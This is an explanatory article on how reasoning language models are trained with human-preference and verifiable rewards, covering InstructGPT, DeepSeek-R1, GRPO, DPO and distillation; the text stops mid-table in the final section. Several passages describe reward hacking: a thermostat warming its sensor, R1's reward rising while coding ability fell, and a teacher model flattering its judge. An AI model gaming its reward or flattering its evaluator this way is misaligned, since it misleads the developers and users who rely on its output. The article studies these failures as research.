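# Training Reasoning Models with Human-Preference Rewards: Effects on the Reliability and Alignment of Decisions

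## What are reasoning models, and how does training on human preferences work?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it gives an answer. Developers train it to do this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Some graders apply fixed rules, such as a program that compares the final number in a math solution with the known answer. Others are models that estimate how much people would like a response. That estimate is called a preference reward, and training a model to increase it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

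Preference rewards came first, turning raw text predictors into usable assistants in 2022. Lambert (2026) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reasoning models still go through large amounts of RLHF. Many requests have no correct answer to check against. But the same models now also make decisions, such as diagnosing an illness, recommending an option, refusing a request, or taking an action with software tools. So it matters whether rewarding what people like also makes these decisions correct, and whether it makes them serve what people wanted.

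### From predicting text to answering questions

Every language model begins with pretraining on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to give a higher probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next in the text. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response $y$ gives the model's probability of producing that response to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. Reinforcement learning researchers call a rule that gives each possible action a probability a policy, so they call a language model in training "the policy".

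A language model can predict text well without being helpful. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) explains that GPT-3 learned to predict the next word of internet text, not to safely do what a user wanted. In an example from Lambert, a large pretrained model from Meta completes "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. A model derived from it through further training names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

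Reinforcement learning is one way to get from the first behavior to the second. The textbook's simplest case is a thermostat that measures a room's temperature at each moment and turns the heater on or off. The designer specifies only the reward, which is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat chooses randomly and the temperature swings. Over many trials it makes the rewarded choices more often, until it has learned to turn the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm.

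For a language model, the prompt corresponds to the room and the entire response is the action. Each trial consists of one prompt and one response. The preference score usually rates the response as a whole, so it doesn't show which sentence was responsible for the score. Unlike the thermostat, which starts with nothing learned, a language model starts with what it learned in pretraining, and further training can damage that as well as improve it.

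A reasoning model works through a problem in a reasoning trace (or chain of thought) before giving its final answer. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek had its model put the trace between special tags ahead of the answer, and used rule-based checks to reward correct answers. Lambert gives an example of a trace for an easy request, a short poem about a goldfish. The model lists possible images, goes over how fish move, tries out a theme, settles on perhaps four stanzas, and notes that it should avoid clichés before writing the poem. On harder problems the trace can run to thousands of tokens. Longer traces use more computation on a question, and in models trained heavily with reinforcement learning, longer responses correlate strongly with better results.

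### The three steps of InstructGPT

Later preference training is based on the method OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, which it built from GPT-3 and deployed in January 2022. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same methods, apart from slight differences in data collection. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps used to train InstructGPT.

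First, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen by a screening test, to write demonstrations of good responses to prompts. Some prompts came from the contractors and others from customers trying out OpenAI's models. The team then trained GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations, which covered about 13,000 prompts.

Training a model to imitate good responses has limits, because good demonstrations are expensive and qualities such as tone or politeness have no single right response to imitate. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (not the textbook of the same title), Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one.

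In the second step, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 training prompts. Each ranking gave between six and 36 pairs of responses. The team used these pairs to train a reward model, which is a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, the score, instead of next-token probabilities. The reward model had 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, because the smaller size saved computing power and training at the larger size could be unstable.

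The third step is reinforcement learning. The policy writes a response to one of about 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy slightly towards higher scores. The reward model replaces human raters at this stage because training needs far more judgments than 40 people could supply. This substitution is also the method's main weakness, because the policy learns from predictions of the contractors' opinions, which can differ from their actual opinions.

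One remedy is to have people compare the current policy's outputs, then repeat the second and third steps with the new comparisons. Most of OpenAI's comparisons, however, were of outputs from the earlier, imitation-trained models. Anthropic, a rival lab, updated its reward models and policies about once a week with new human feedback, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022).

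InstructGPT's training used less than 2% of the computing and data that had gone into pretraining, but it had a large effect. Raters preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and when the two models were the same size, they chose InstructGPT 85% of the time. OpenAI suggested that the procedure mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. Lambert thinks a view like this is likely to hold for such light training, but less well for the heavy reinforcement learning used in today's frontier models.

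### Turning comparisons into a score

A ranking contains no scores, so the reward model needs some way of getting from "A beat B" to a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that each response has a hidden strength $r$, and that a rater picks A over B with probability

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

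The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If response A scores 1.2 and response B scores 0.2, the difference is 1, and $\sigma(1) = 1/(1 + 0.368) \approx 0.73$, so the predicted chance that a rater picks A is about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. In the second case, training raises B's score relative to A's.

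Only the gap between scores matters. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 give the same 73%, so a reward of 1.2 means nothing by itself. (OpenAI set the zero point by convention, so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged 0.) This matters for decisions because the comparisons show which of several responses to a prompt people liked more, and a wrong answer still wins if the other one is worse.

Human preference data is also noisy, because people often disagree about which response is better. Ouyang and colleagues found that the contractors who produced their training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. To see whether the results carried over to other people, the team hired a second group without the screening test, and its members agreed 77.3% of the time. The team also split its contractors into five groups, trained reward models on data from four and tested them on the fifth.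 The reward models predicted the choices of contractors in their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the held-out group 69.6% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The reward model's 72.4% accuracy is close to the 72.6% rate at which raters agreed with each other, but the highest accuracy it could have reached depends on how their disagreement was spread across the pairs. Suppose raters choose independently. If they choose at random on some pairs and all agree on the rest, a perfect reward model would predict about 73% of choices. If every pair is equally contentious, it would predict about 84%. To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons labeled by only one contractor each, so its data could hardly separate careless choices from real differences of opinion. In either case, the score used as the target in the third step doesn't match the rater's choice in more than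 a quarter of comparisons.

### What the training maximizes

With a reward model in hand, the obvious plan is to train the policy for the highest average score. Liu and colleagues explain what goes wrong: the reward model is imperfect, and a policy with nothing to hold it back may drift towards responses that exploit the imperfections. The standard objective therefore subtracts a cost:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

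The first term is the expected reward, the average score over the training prompts and the responses that the policy writes. The second is the KL penalty. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, typically the imitation-trained model from the first step. It is the average of $\log(\pi / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, and it is zero when the two models are identical. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the reference to write some response, the logarithm is 2.3. At $\beta = 0.1$, that response needs an extra 0.23 points of reward to offset the penalty.

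The number $\beta$ thus sets how much extra reward justifies a given distance from the reference model. The exact solution to the objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose that the reference model writes only responses A and B from before, each half the time. At $\beta = 1$, the best policy writes A 73% of the time, exactly the rate at which raters would pick it. At $\beta = 0.1$, the same one-point gap in reward produces odds of about 22,000 to 1 in favor of A. A low $\beta$ therefore turns a mild majority preference into a near-certain choice, and it amplifies mistakes in the reward model in the same way.

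Reinforcement learning lowered InstructGPT's scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". Mixing pretraining text into the training recovered much of the loss and worked better than increasing $\beta$. Even with these measures, optimizing the reward past some point leads to over-optimization, where the reward keeps rising but the result that people wanted gets worse.

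### When a check replaces the reward model

For some tasks, a program can check the response, so no model has to predict human opinion. *Tulu 3* (2024), a project of the Allen Institute for AI, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training that keeps the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, but replaces the reward model with a verification function. The function gives 10 points for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. For about 15,000 math problems, a program extracted the final answer and compared it with the known one. For roughly another 15,000 prompts, a program checked whether the response followed a precise instruction.

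Lambert compares the two kinds of reward through examples. A program can check whether a model's answer for the sum of all primes below 20 is 77, and it can test a function that returns Fibonacci numbers by running the code on inputs whose outputs are known. No such test exists for an explanation of opportunity cost, so a person has to judge its clarity, completeness and helpfulness, or a reward model has to predict that judgment.

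In reasoning training with verifiable rewards, the model writes several answers to each question, and training shifts it towards the correct ones. This process repeats, sometimes returning to the same questions hundreds of times. A question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong contributes nothing, because all the answers get the same score. Many developers therefore start by keeping only the questions that their model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

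A check on a final number is hard to game, and many long reasoning runs have dropped the KL penalty partly for that reason. But the check ignores the reasoning, so a solution earns full marks even if it reaches 77 through two errors that cancel out, or if nobody can follow it. A mechanical check also doesn't prevent the model from getting worse at other tasks. In the *Tulu 3* experiments, the further the policy moved from its starting point, the lower its average score across all tests tended to be, even though the reward depended on whether answers were correct. A preference reward can respond to anything a rater might notice, but it is much easier to game.

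### Reliability, alignment and the gap between reward and goal

A reward may improve some properties of a model's decisions but not others. Decisions are reliable if they are correct, consistent and well calibrated. A consistent model gives the same answer when a question is reworded, and a well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence. Decisions are aligned if they serve the intended goal and respect the limits that the developer or user has stated.

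A model can be reliable or aligned without being both. One that gives accurate instructions for something its rules forbid is reliable but misaligned. A medical assistant that follows every rule and addresses the patient's exact question but gets the dose wrong is aligned in its aims but unreliable. The two parts of alignment, doing what the user asks and following the rules, can also conflict. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size because it had become better at following instructions.

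Ouyang and colleagues used a similar idea of alignment, acting in accordance with the user's intentions, and divided it into being helpful, honest and harmless. Honesty is about whether a model's statements match its beliefs, but they had no way to read those beliefs, so they measured whether the statements were true. It was also difficult to say whose intentions the model was being aligned with. The contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers and guessed at the wishes of customers they had never met. Ouyang and colleagues claim that the method can align a model with a particular group, and they do not present these contractors as the right people to ask.

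The true objective is what the designers or users want from a decision, and the reward is a stand-in for it. For example, a family wants a warm living room, but the thermostat's reward depends on a sensor on the wall. If the system also controls a lamp right under the sensor, it may well learn by trial and error to warm the sensor with the lamp instead of heating the room. The sensor then reads 70 and the system keeps receiving its reward, but the room stays cold. This can happen with every part working, because the sensor reading was a good stand-in for comfort only as long as heating the room was the only way to change it.

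RLHF trains a model to earn raters' approval, which can differ from what its developers want. OpenAI knowingly introduced one such difference with InstructGPT. Its contractors put helpfulness to the user first during training, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about". Another difference was unintended. The instructions asked raters to reward humility about what one can know. When someone asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and discussed the cannonball's size, weight and density, although the pumpkin would very likely explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that raters had tended to favor hedged answers and that the reward model learned this preference.

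## How is a preference reward added to a model trained to reason?

DeepSeek trained its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, without a preference reward. It started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, and applied 10,400 steps (updates to the policy) of reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. The reward gave equal weight to answering correctly and to putting the reasoning between the required tags. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But R1-Zero's reasoning traces were hard to read and mixed English and Chinese within a single trace. The model was also weak at writing and open-ended questions, which its training had left out.

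DeepSeek designed its next model, R1, to keep the reasoning and add the qualities people like. Its training is unusually well documented. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published the results of each training stage in a peer-reviewed *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, and the long version of the paper describes the reward models in detail.

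### The four stages of R1

DeepSeek started again from the base model and used R1-Zero mainly to generate examples. R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each of thousands of problems, and DeepSeek kept those with a correct answer and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of these solutions in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. In the first stage, DeepSeek trained the base model to imitate these examples.

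Human preferences influenced R1 through the rewritten traces, before any reward model was used. These traces tend to use "I", where R1-Zero used "we" or avoided pronouns, because users find first-person reasoning more engaging. DeepSeek acknowledges that this style may also lead people to trust the model more than they should.

The second stage was reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with rule-based rewards. In the third, the resulting model answered each of a larger set of reasoning prompts many times, and DeepSeek kept only the correct answers, about 600,000 in total. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation, factual questions and other general tasks, then started again from the base model and fine-tuned it on all of these examples. The fourth stage was another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning, and was the only stage in which DeepSeek used a preference reward.

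### Which prompts receive which reward

DeepSeek writes the reward for this last stage as a sum:

$$R = R_{\text{reasoning}} + R_{\text{general}} + R_{\text{language}}.$$

The formula describes a batch of mixed prompts, and no single prompt receives every term. The reasoning term applies to about 80,000 math, coding, science and logic questions, and comes from the same kind of mechanical checks as in R1-Zero. The general term applies to 66,000 helpfulness prompts, such as requests for creative writing, editing or role-play, and 12,000 safety prompts. For each of these prompts, it adds a reward for correct formatting to the score from the matching reward model, either helpfulness or safety.

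This division affects what the model can learn about decisions. For example, the helpfulness set includes factual questions whose answers no program checks, so their reward depends on whether the reward model rates a correct answer above a wrong one.

The language term applies to both kinds of prompt. It is the share of words in the reasoning trace that belong to the target language, so a trace with 380 such words out of 400 earns 0.95. When DeepSeek tested the term on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters, the language stayed stable and math scores stayed about the same, but coding scores fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer traces they can read, so the reward serves a human preference even though a program computes it.

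### Two reward models and their labels

DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on pairs of responses, using its own chat model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge which response in each pair was better. It prompted DeepSeek-V3 to write its own answer first, compare both responses with it and correct any mistakes. DeepSeek-V3 then had to consider whether each response was helpful, relevant and concise, and choose one of five verdicts, from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better".

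Language models often favor a response because of its position, so DeepSeek ran each comparison four times with the responses in random order and averaged the results. It kept only pairs with a clear difference in score and made sure that preferred and rejected responses had similar lengths across the dataset. This left 66,000 pairs, and none of the prompts was a reasoning question.

The "human preference" in R1's helpfulness reward is therefore largely a model's judgment. People wrote many of the prompts, and DeepSeek-V3 had learned from human data, but the labeling procedure has no step where a person corrects its judgments. If DeepSeek-V3 consistently rates a certain kind of wrong answer higher, the reward model will learn to do the same. Keeping only pairs with clear differences also has a drawback, because during reinforcement learning the reward model has to rank one policy's responses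 to the same prompt, and these can be much more alike than the pairs it learned from.

The safety reward model learned from 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe" under written guidelines. It judges one response at a time instead of comparing two. It also reads more: the safety model scores the reasoning trace and the final summary, while the helpfulness model scores only the summary. DeepSeek wanted the helpfulness reward to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, but it wanted to catch harmful content wherever it appeared. (Penalizing what a model writes in its trace can also make the trace less honest.)

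### How GRPO turns scores into updates

The training algorithm needs a baseline to determine whether a score of 2.02 should make a response more or less likely. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of the RLHF textbook, Lambert defines the advantage of a response as how good it is relative to average. PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, estimates that average with an additional language model, which predicts the eventual reward from a partly written response. Such predictions are difficult for long reasoning traces because the reasoning model may later reverse its early conclusions.

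DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the additional model. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of $G$ responses (16 for R1), and each response's advantage is its distance from the group's average reward, in standard deviations:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose four of 16 answers to a math problem are correct and receive a reward of 1, while the rest receive 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely, and it weights each one more heavily because they are rare.

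Suppose that a reward model gives four responses scores of 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03. The mean is 2.015 and the standard deviation is about 0.011, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of −5, 0, 5 and 10 would produce exactly the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes all information about the size of the gaps between scores. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.03 means that a rater would pick the best of the four over the worst only 50.7% of the time, but GRPO gives the responses the same advantages as if the best were clearly better.

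Mechanical checks are much less prone to this problem because they produce exact ties, and a group of tied responses produces no update. A reward model almost never gives two responses identical scores, so nearly every group produces an update, even when the responses are equally good.

How much harm this does depends on whether the reward model's errors are random or consistent. Random errors tend to cancel out because they push updates from different prompts in different directions, but even a small consistent bias does not. For example, a reward model that adds 0.01 for a confident tone will favor the more confident answer in many close comparisons, and each of these will produce a full-sized update.

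The same arithmetic applies when rewards are added together. Suppose that four solutions to a math problem are all correct and well formatted, and that their traces have 96%, 97%, 98% and 99% of their words in the target language. The advantages again range from −1.34 to 1.34, and the entire update on that question depends on language. A reward term with a small weight can therefore determine the update if it is the only term that varies within the group.

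Developers can leave out the division by the standard deviation. The training objective for agent tasks in *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, only subtracts the group's mean. The four near-ties would then have advantages between −0.015 and 0.015, about 90 times smaller. But a reward with a large numerical range can then outweigh the others.

GRPO finally adjusts the policy to maximize

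$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

averaged over prompts. Here $\rho_i$ is the response's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote it. The clip function limits how much one batch can change the policy, and the last term is the KL penalty. Both limits were loose for R1. In the first round of reinforcement learning, whose settings mostly carried over to the second, DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10, so the objective stops encouraging a good response only once it has become 11 times as likely. It set $\beta$ to 0.001. At that value, making a response ten times as likely as under the reference model costs about 0.002, compared with advantages of around 1. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every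 400 steps, so the penalty never tied the policy to its original starting point.

### Why preference came last and stopped early

With such loose limits, the main protection against a flawed reward model was to keep training on it short. DeepSeek introduced the general prompts and their preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* plots one such case in a supplementary section, where the helpfulness reward kept rising as the model trained on it while performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, fell.

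Hidden tests score competition programs, so a judge's taste can't explain the fall. The helpfulness reward model was never trained on reasoning questions. Rewarding responses it scored highly in ordinary conversation damaged an ability it didn't measure, because the same parameters handle conversation and programming. DeepSeek attributes the fall to systematic biases in the reward model. The plot is a single example of over-optimization, and it doesn't establish that 400 steps is safe for other models or reward models.

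If each step used 32 prompts, as in the first round of reinforcement learning, the 400-step limit allowed only 12,800 prompts, at most about a sixth of the 78,000 general prompts DeepSeek had collected. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek ruled out learned reward models because models tend to exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning and retraining them takes a lot of compute.

### What the last stage changed

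The results from Guo and colleagues show how several abilities change across the training stages. In AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard, a version of GPT-4 compares pairs of responses to open-ended prompts, so these tests measure something close to preference. IF-Eval measures whether a response follows precise instructions, such as a required format.

| Test | R1-Zero | After stage 1 (Dev1) | After stage 2 (Dev2) | After stage 3 (Dev3) | After stage 4 (R1) |
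|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces (rating) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| IF-Eval (%) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (%) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The last stage raised AlpacaEval 2.0 by 25.5 points and ArenaHard by 16.7, but AIME by only 1.7. Guo and colleagues conclude that it mainly improved instruction-following and user preference, and that math and code improved only marginally because earlier stages had already trained the model heavily on them. The coding gain was more than marginal, though, since the Codeforces rating rose by 283 points, more than in any earlier stage.

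These gains can't be attributed to the preference reward alone. The stage's first 1,300 steps had no preference reward, and the last 400 introduced new prompts as well as new rewards. The Codeforces gain probably came from the coding rewards, since the helpfulness reward lowered Codeforces performance when DeepSeek trained on it for longer. The preference reward probably does account for much of the gain on preference benchmarks. In stage 2, reinforcement learning on reasoning raised AIME by 15 points, but AlpacaEval rose by less than six and ArenaHard fell, so more training of that kind would be unlikely to add 17 points to ArenaHard. Confirming the preference reward's effect would take a second run of the last stage without it.

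The ArenaHard score is also partly circular. DeepSeek-V3 judged the reward model's training pairs using Arena-Hard's prompt format, so R1 trained on a reward derived from the test's judging instructions. A different model judged the test itself, which reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it. Human votes are a more independent check. On Chatbot Arena, users choose between two anonymous responses, and on January 24, 2025, R1 shared first place with models from OpenAI and Google in a ranking that adjusts for length and formatting. People liked the finished model, but the ranking can't show how much of that came from the last stage.

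### Preference before verification

The Allen Institute for AI uses the opposite order. Its Tulu 3 recipe uses imitation training, then direct preference optimization (DPO), then RLVR. Its reasoning model Olmo 3 follows the same sequence.

DPO learns from pairs of responses without training a reward model. It starts from the best policy for the RLHF objective, which weights the reference model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives

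$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt. Any policy therefore implies a reward, the one for which it would be the best policy. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so $c(x)$ cancels, and the reward model's loss becomes a loss for the policy itself:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right).$$

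Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the implied chance of preferring the chosen response is 53% and the loss is 0.63.

DPO is simple and takes little compute because the policy doesn't generate responses during training. For the same reason, the policy gets no feedback on mistakes that don't appear in the stored preference pairs. It also can't discover responses that a reward model overrates, though it can still learn any biases in how the preferred responses were chosen.

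In *Olmo 3* (2025), preference training gave the model a better starting point for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). When the team trained the model to imitate only the chosen responses, its scores fell on every test. DPO on the same data raised them, so the useful information was in the contrast between the better and worse responses. The team then gave a 7-billion-parameter model 1,000 steps of RLVR, starting from versions with and without DPO. Both improved, but the version without DPO never outperformed the other.

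The order of training also determines which reward influences the model last. In the Olmo 3 recipe, later training on correct answers can undo some of the effects of the preference stage. R1's training applies the preference reward at the end, so no later stage can correct any problems it causes.

Few of the leading labs that publish their recipes still use DPO for reasoning models. In Interconnects' 2026 podcast episode *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Timbers, who worked on Olmo 3, says that most others have dropped it since R1 and put preferences into the reward during reinforcement learning. Lambert, who hosts the podcast and also worked on Olmo 3, says the institute's recipe is simple partly because of the organization's size, since more complicated recipes need more teams.

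### Specialist teachers

In 2026, several developers switched from mixing all their rewards in one final run to training a separate specialist model for each area. They then combine the specialists into a single model through distillation, which trains one model (the student) to match the output probabilities of another (the teacher). Lambert and Timbers (2026) give two main reasons in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*. When a single run mixes math, code and agent tasks, improving performance in one area eventually worsens performance in another, and separate teams can train specialists in parallel.

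The electronics company Xiaomi introduced the multi-teacher version in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). After imitation training, Xiaomi trained separate teachers for search, coding, tool use, math, general reasoning and safety. The student then wrote responses of its own, and the teacher for that kind of prompt graded every token with the advantage

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

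If the student gave a token a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is 0.69 and the token becomes more likely. If the student's probability was 0.4 and the teacher's is 0.1, the advantage is −1.39. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes this as a one-line change to GRPO that replaces the comparison within a group with a comparison to a teacher. The teacher comparison gives much more detailed feedback than a single score for the whole response. By default, Xiaomi also adds an ordinary advantage based on the outcome.

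Xiaomi's own results are more mixed than its claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in all domains. On the 2025 AIME, the student rose from 89.3% to 94.1%, slightly above its best teacher. On the two Arena-Hard tests, no teacher scored higher than the student had before distillation. After distillation, the student's score rose from 50.0 to 54.1 on hard prompts but fell from 90.1 to 86.2 on creative writing. Distillation transferred math skills more reliably than the ability to write what people (or judges standing in for them) like.

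Developers still train some of the teacher models with preference rewards. For helpfulness and safety, Xiaomi has a language model score responses against detailed rubrics and reference answers. Zhipu AI trains GLM-5 in successive stages for reasoning, agent tasks and general conversation. The conversation stage combines rules, reward models that output only a score, and language models that write evaluations. According to *GLM-5*, the score-only models give less noisy signals than the written evaluations but are easier to exploit. Training in stages weakened skills the model had learned earlier, so Zhipu finishes with distillation, using the final models from the earlier stages as teachers. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek replaces the mixed final stage with distillation from more than ten teachers. It also replaces score-only reward models with the policy itself, which judges responses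 against rubrics.

With distillation, a preference reward can affect the final model indirectly. If a teacher learned to flatter its judge, the student learns to imitate the flattery, even if it never receives a score from that judge. Many decisions also involve more than one specialty. An answer about a child's medicine, for example, needs the right dose, a clear explanation and appropriate caution. But *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes an engineering model with four teachers in which only one teacher guides each response. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that developers have to decide which teacher is relevant, how much weight to give it and what to do when teachers' behaviors conflict.

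Not everyone has adopted this approach. Lambert and Timbers note that the published recipe for Kimi K2.5 doesn't mention it, and that MAI-Thinking-1 is instead trained to combine its specialists by imitating their written traces, then goes through a final round of reinforcement learning. But the approach has spread quickly. In a December lecture, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) lists the latest GPT models among those that use it.

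### How much of the training is still about preference?

Judging by published recipes, preference rewards now make up a minority of reinforcement learning for reasoning models. R1's training used them only in the last stage of reinforcement learning, in fewer than a quarter of that stage's steps. Xiaomi lists 320,000 agent tasks for MiMo-V2-Flash, most of which have software tests or known answers. Lambert says on Interconnects that reward models still exist but are no longer the key target of reinforcement learning.

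That seems to conflict with the RLHF textbook's statement that reasoning models still go through large amounts of RLHF. Both can be true, because a developer could do as much preference training as before while total reinforcement learning grew. According to Lambert's December lecture, R1's reinforcement learning used about 5% as much GPU time as its pretraining. For Beam, a model from October 2026, the figure is more than 170%. Much of the growth has gone into agent tasks, where a model works with software and a program can often check the result.

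The human role has changed even more than the share. InstructGPT's reward came from contractors who ranked responses. Lambert guesses that synthetic data now plays a much bigger role than human comparisons, and DeepSeek reports that its new judge needs only "a minimal set of diverse human annotations". People also contribute in other ways. Zhipu, for example, uses expert-written responses as examples of style because it found that training only on model-written text produces often verbose and formulaic prose.

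## Does reasoning before answering help when the reward is human preference?

The results for R1 include no matched model that answers directly, so we can't tell from them whether a reasoning trace helps a model earn a preference reward. Testing this requires pairs of models trained on the same prompts with the same reward, one that reasons before answering and one that answers directly. A trace might help with open-ended requests, since people often plan an essay or a week of meals before writing it. But it might also add little, because such requests have no single correct answer to work out.

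### Training matched pairs

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, trained such pairs. Their method for the reasoning models is called reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking (RLMT). The policy writes a trace $z$ and then a response $y$, and training maximizes

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{(z,\,y) \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\; r(x, y)\Big].$$

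The score $r$ depends on the prompt and the response but not on the reasoning trace $z$, so a trace affects the reward only through the response that follows it. Suppose a policy generates eight meal plans for the same user, and the plans score higher when the trace begins by listing the user's allergies. Training then makes such lists more likely, even though the reward model doesn't score them directly.

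The reward model, Skywork-v1-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, was trained on human preference data. The prompts were about 7,500 real user requests from WildChat-IF, a conversational part of the Tulu 3 data. The team trained base and Instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B; the Instruct versions had already been trained as assistants by their developers. In most runs, the team first trained the model to imitate about 6,000 responses from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been prompted to write a plan before each response. For models without reasoning, the team removed the plans. The "zero" runs skipped this step and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base models.

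The study covered 40 training runs with three algorithms: GRPO, PPO and a version of DPO that samples its preference pairs from the model itself. Its main measure was the average of three chat benchmarks scored by judge models. AlpacaEval 2 and ArenaHardV2 run from 0 to 100, while WildBench runs from −100 (responses much worse than GPT-4's) to 100 (much better). The reasoning model had the higher chat average in 17 of 18 pairs and tied in the other.

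Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO gave the best results:

| Test | Original model | Imitation, no trace | Imitation, trace | GRPO, no trace | GRPO, trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat average | 10.1 | 18.5 | 19.4 | 35.8 | 44.0 |
| Creative writing | 55.0 | 78.5 | 78.7 | 83.6 | 84.3 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 36.4 | 31.1 | 32.5 | 31.8 | 34.0 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 70.0 | 64.8 | 70.6 | 71.7 | 70.0 |
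| IFBench (precise instructions) | 23.8 | 23.5 | 24.8 | 21.1 | 22.1 |
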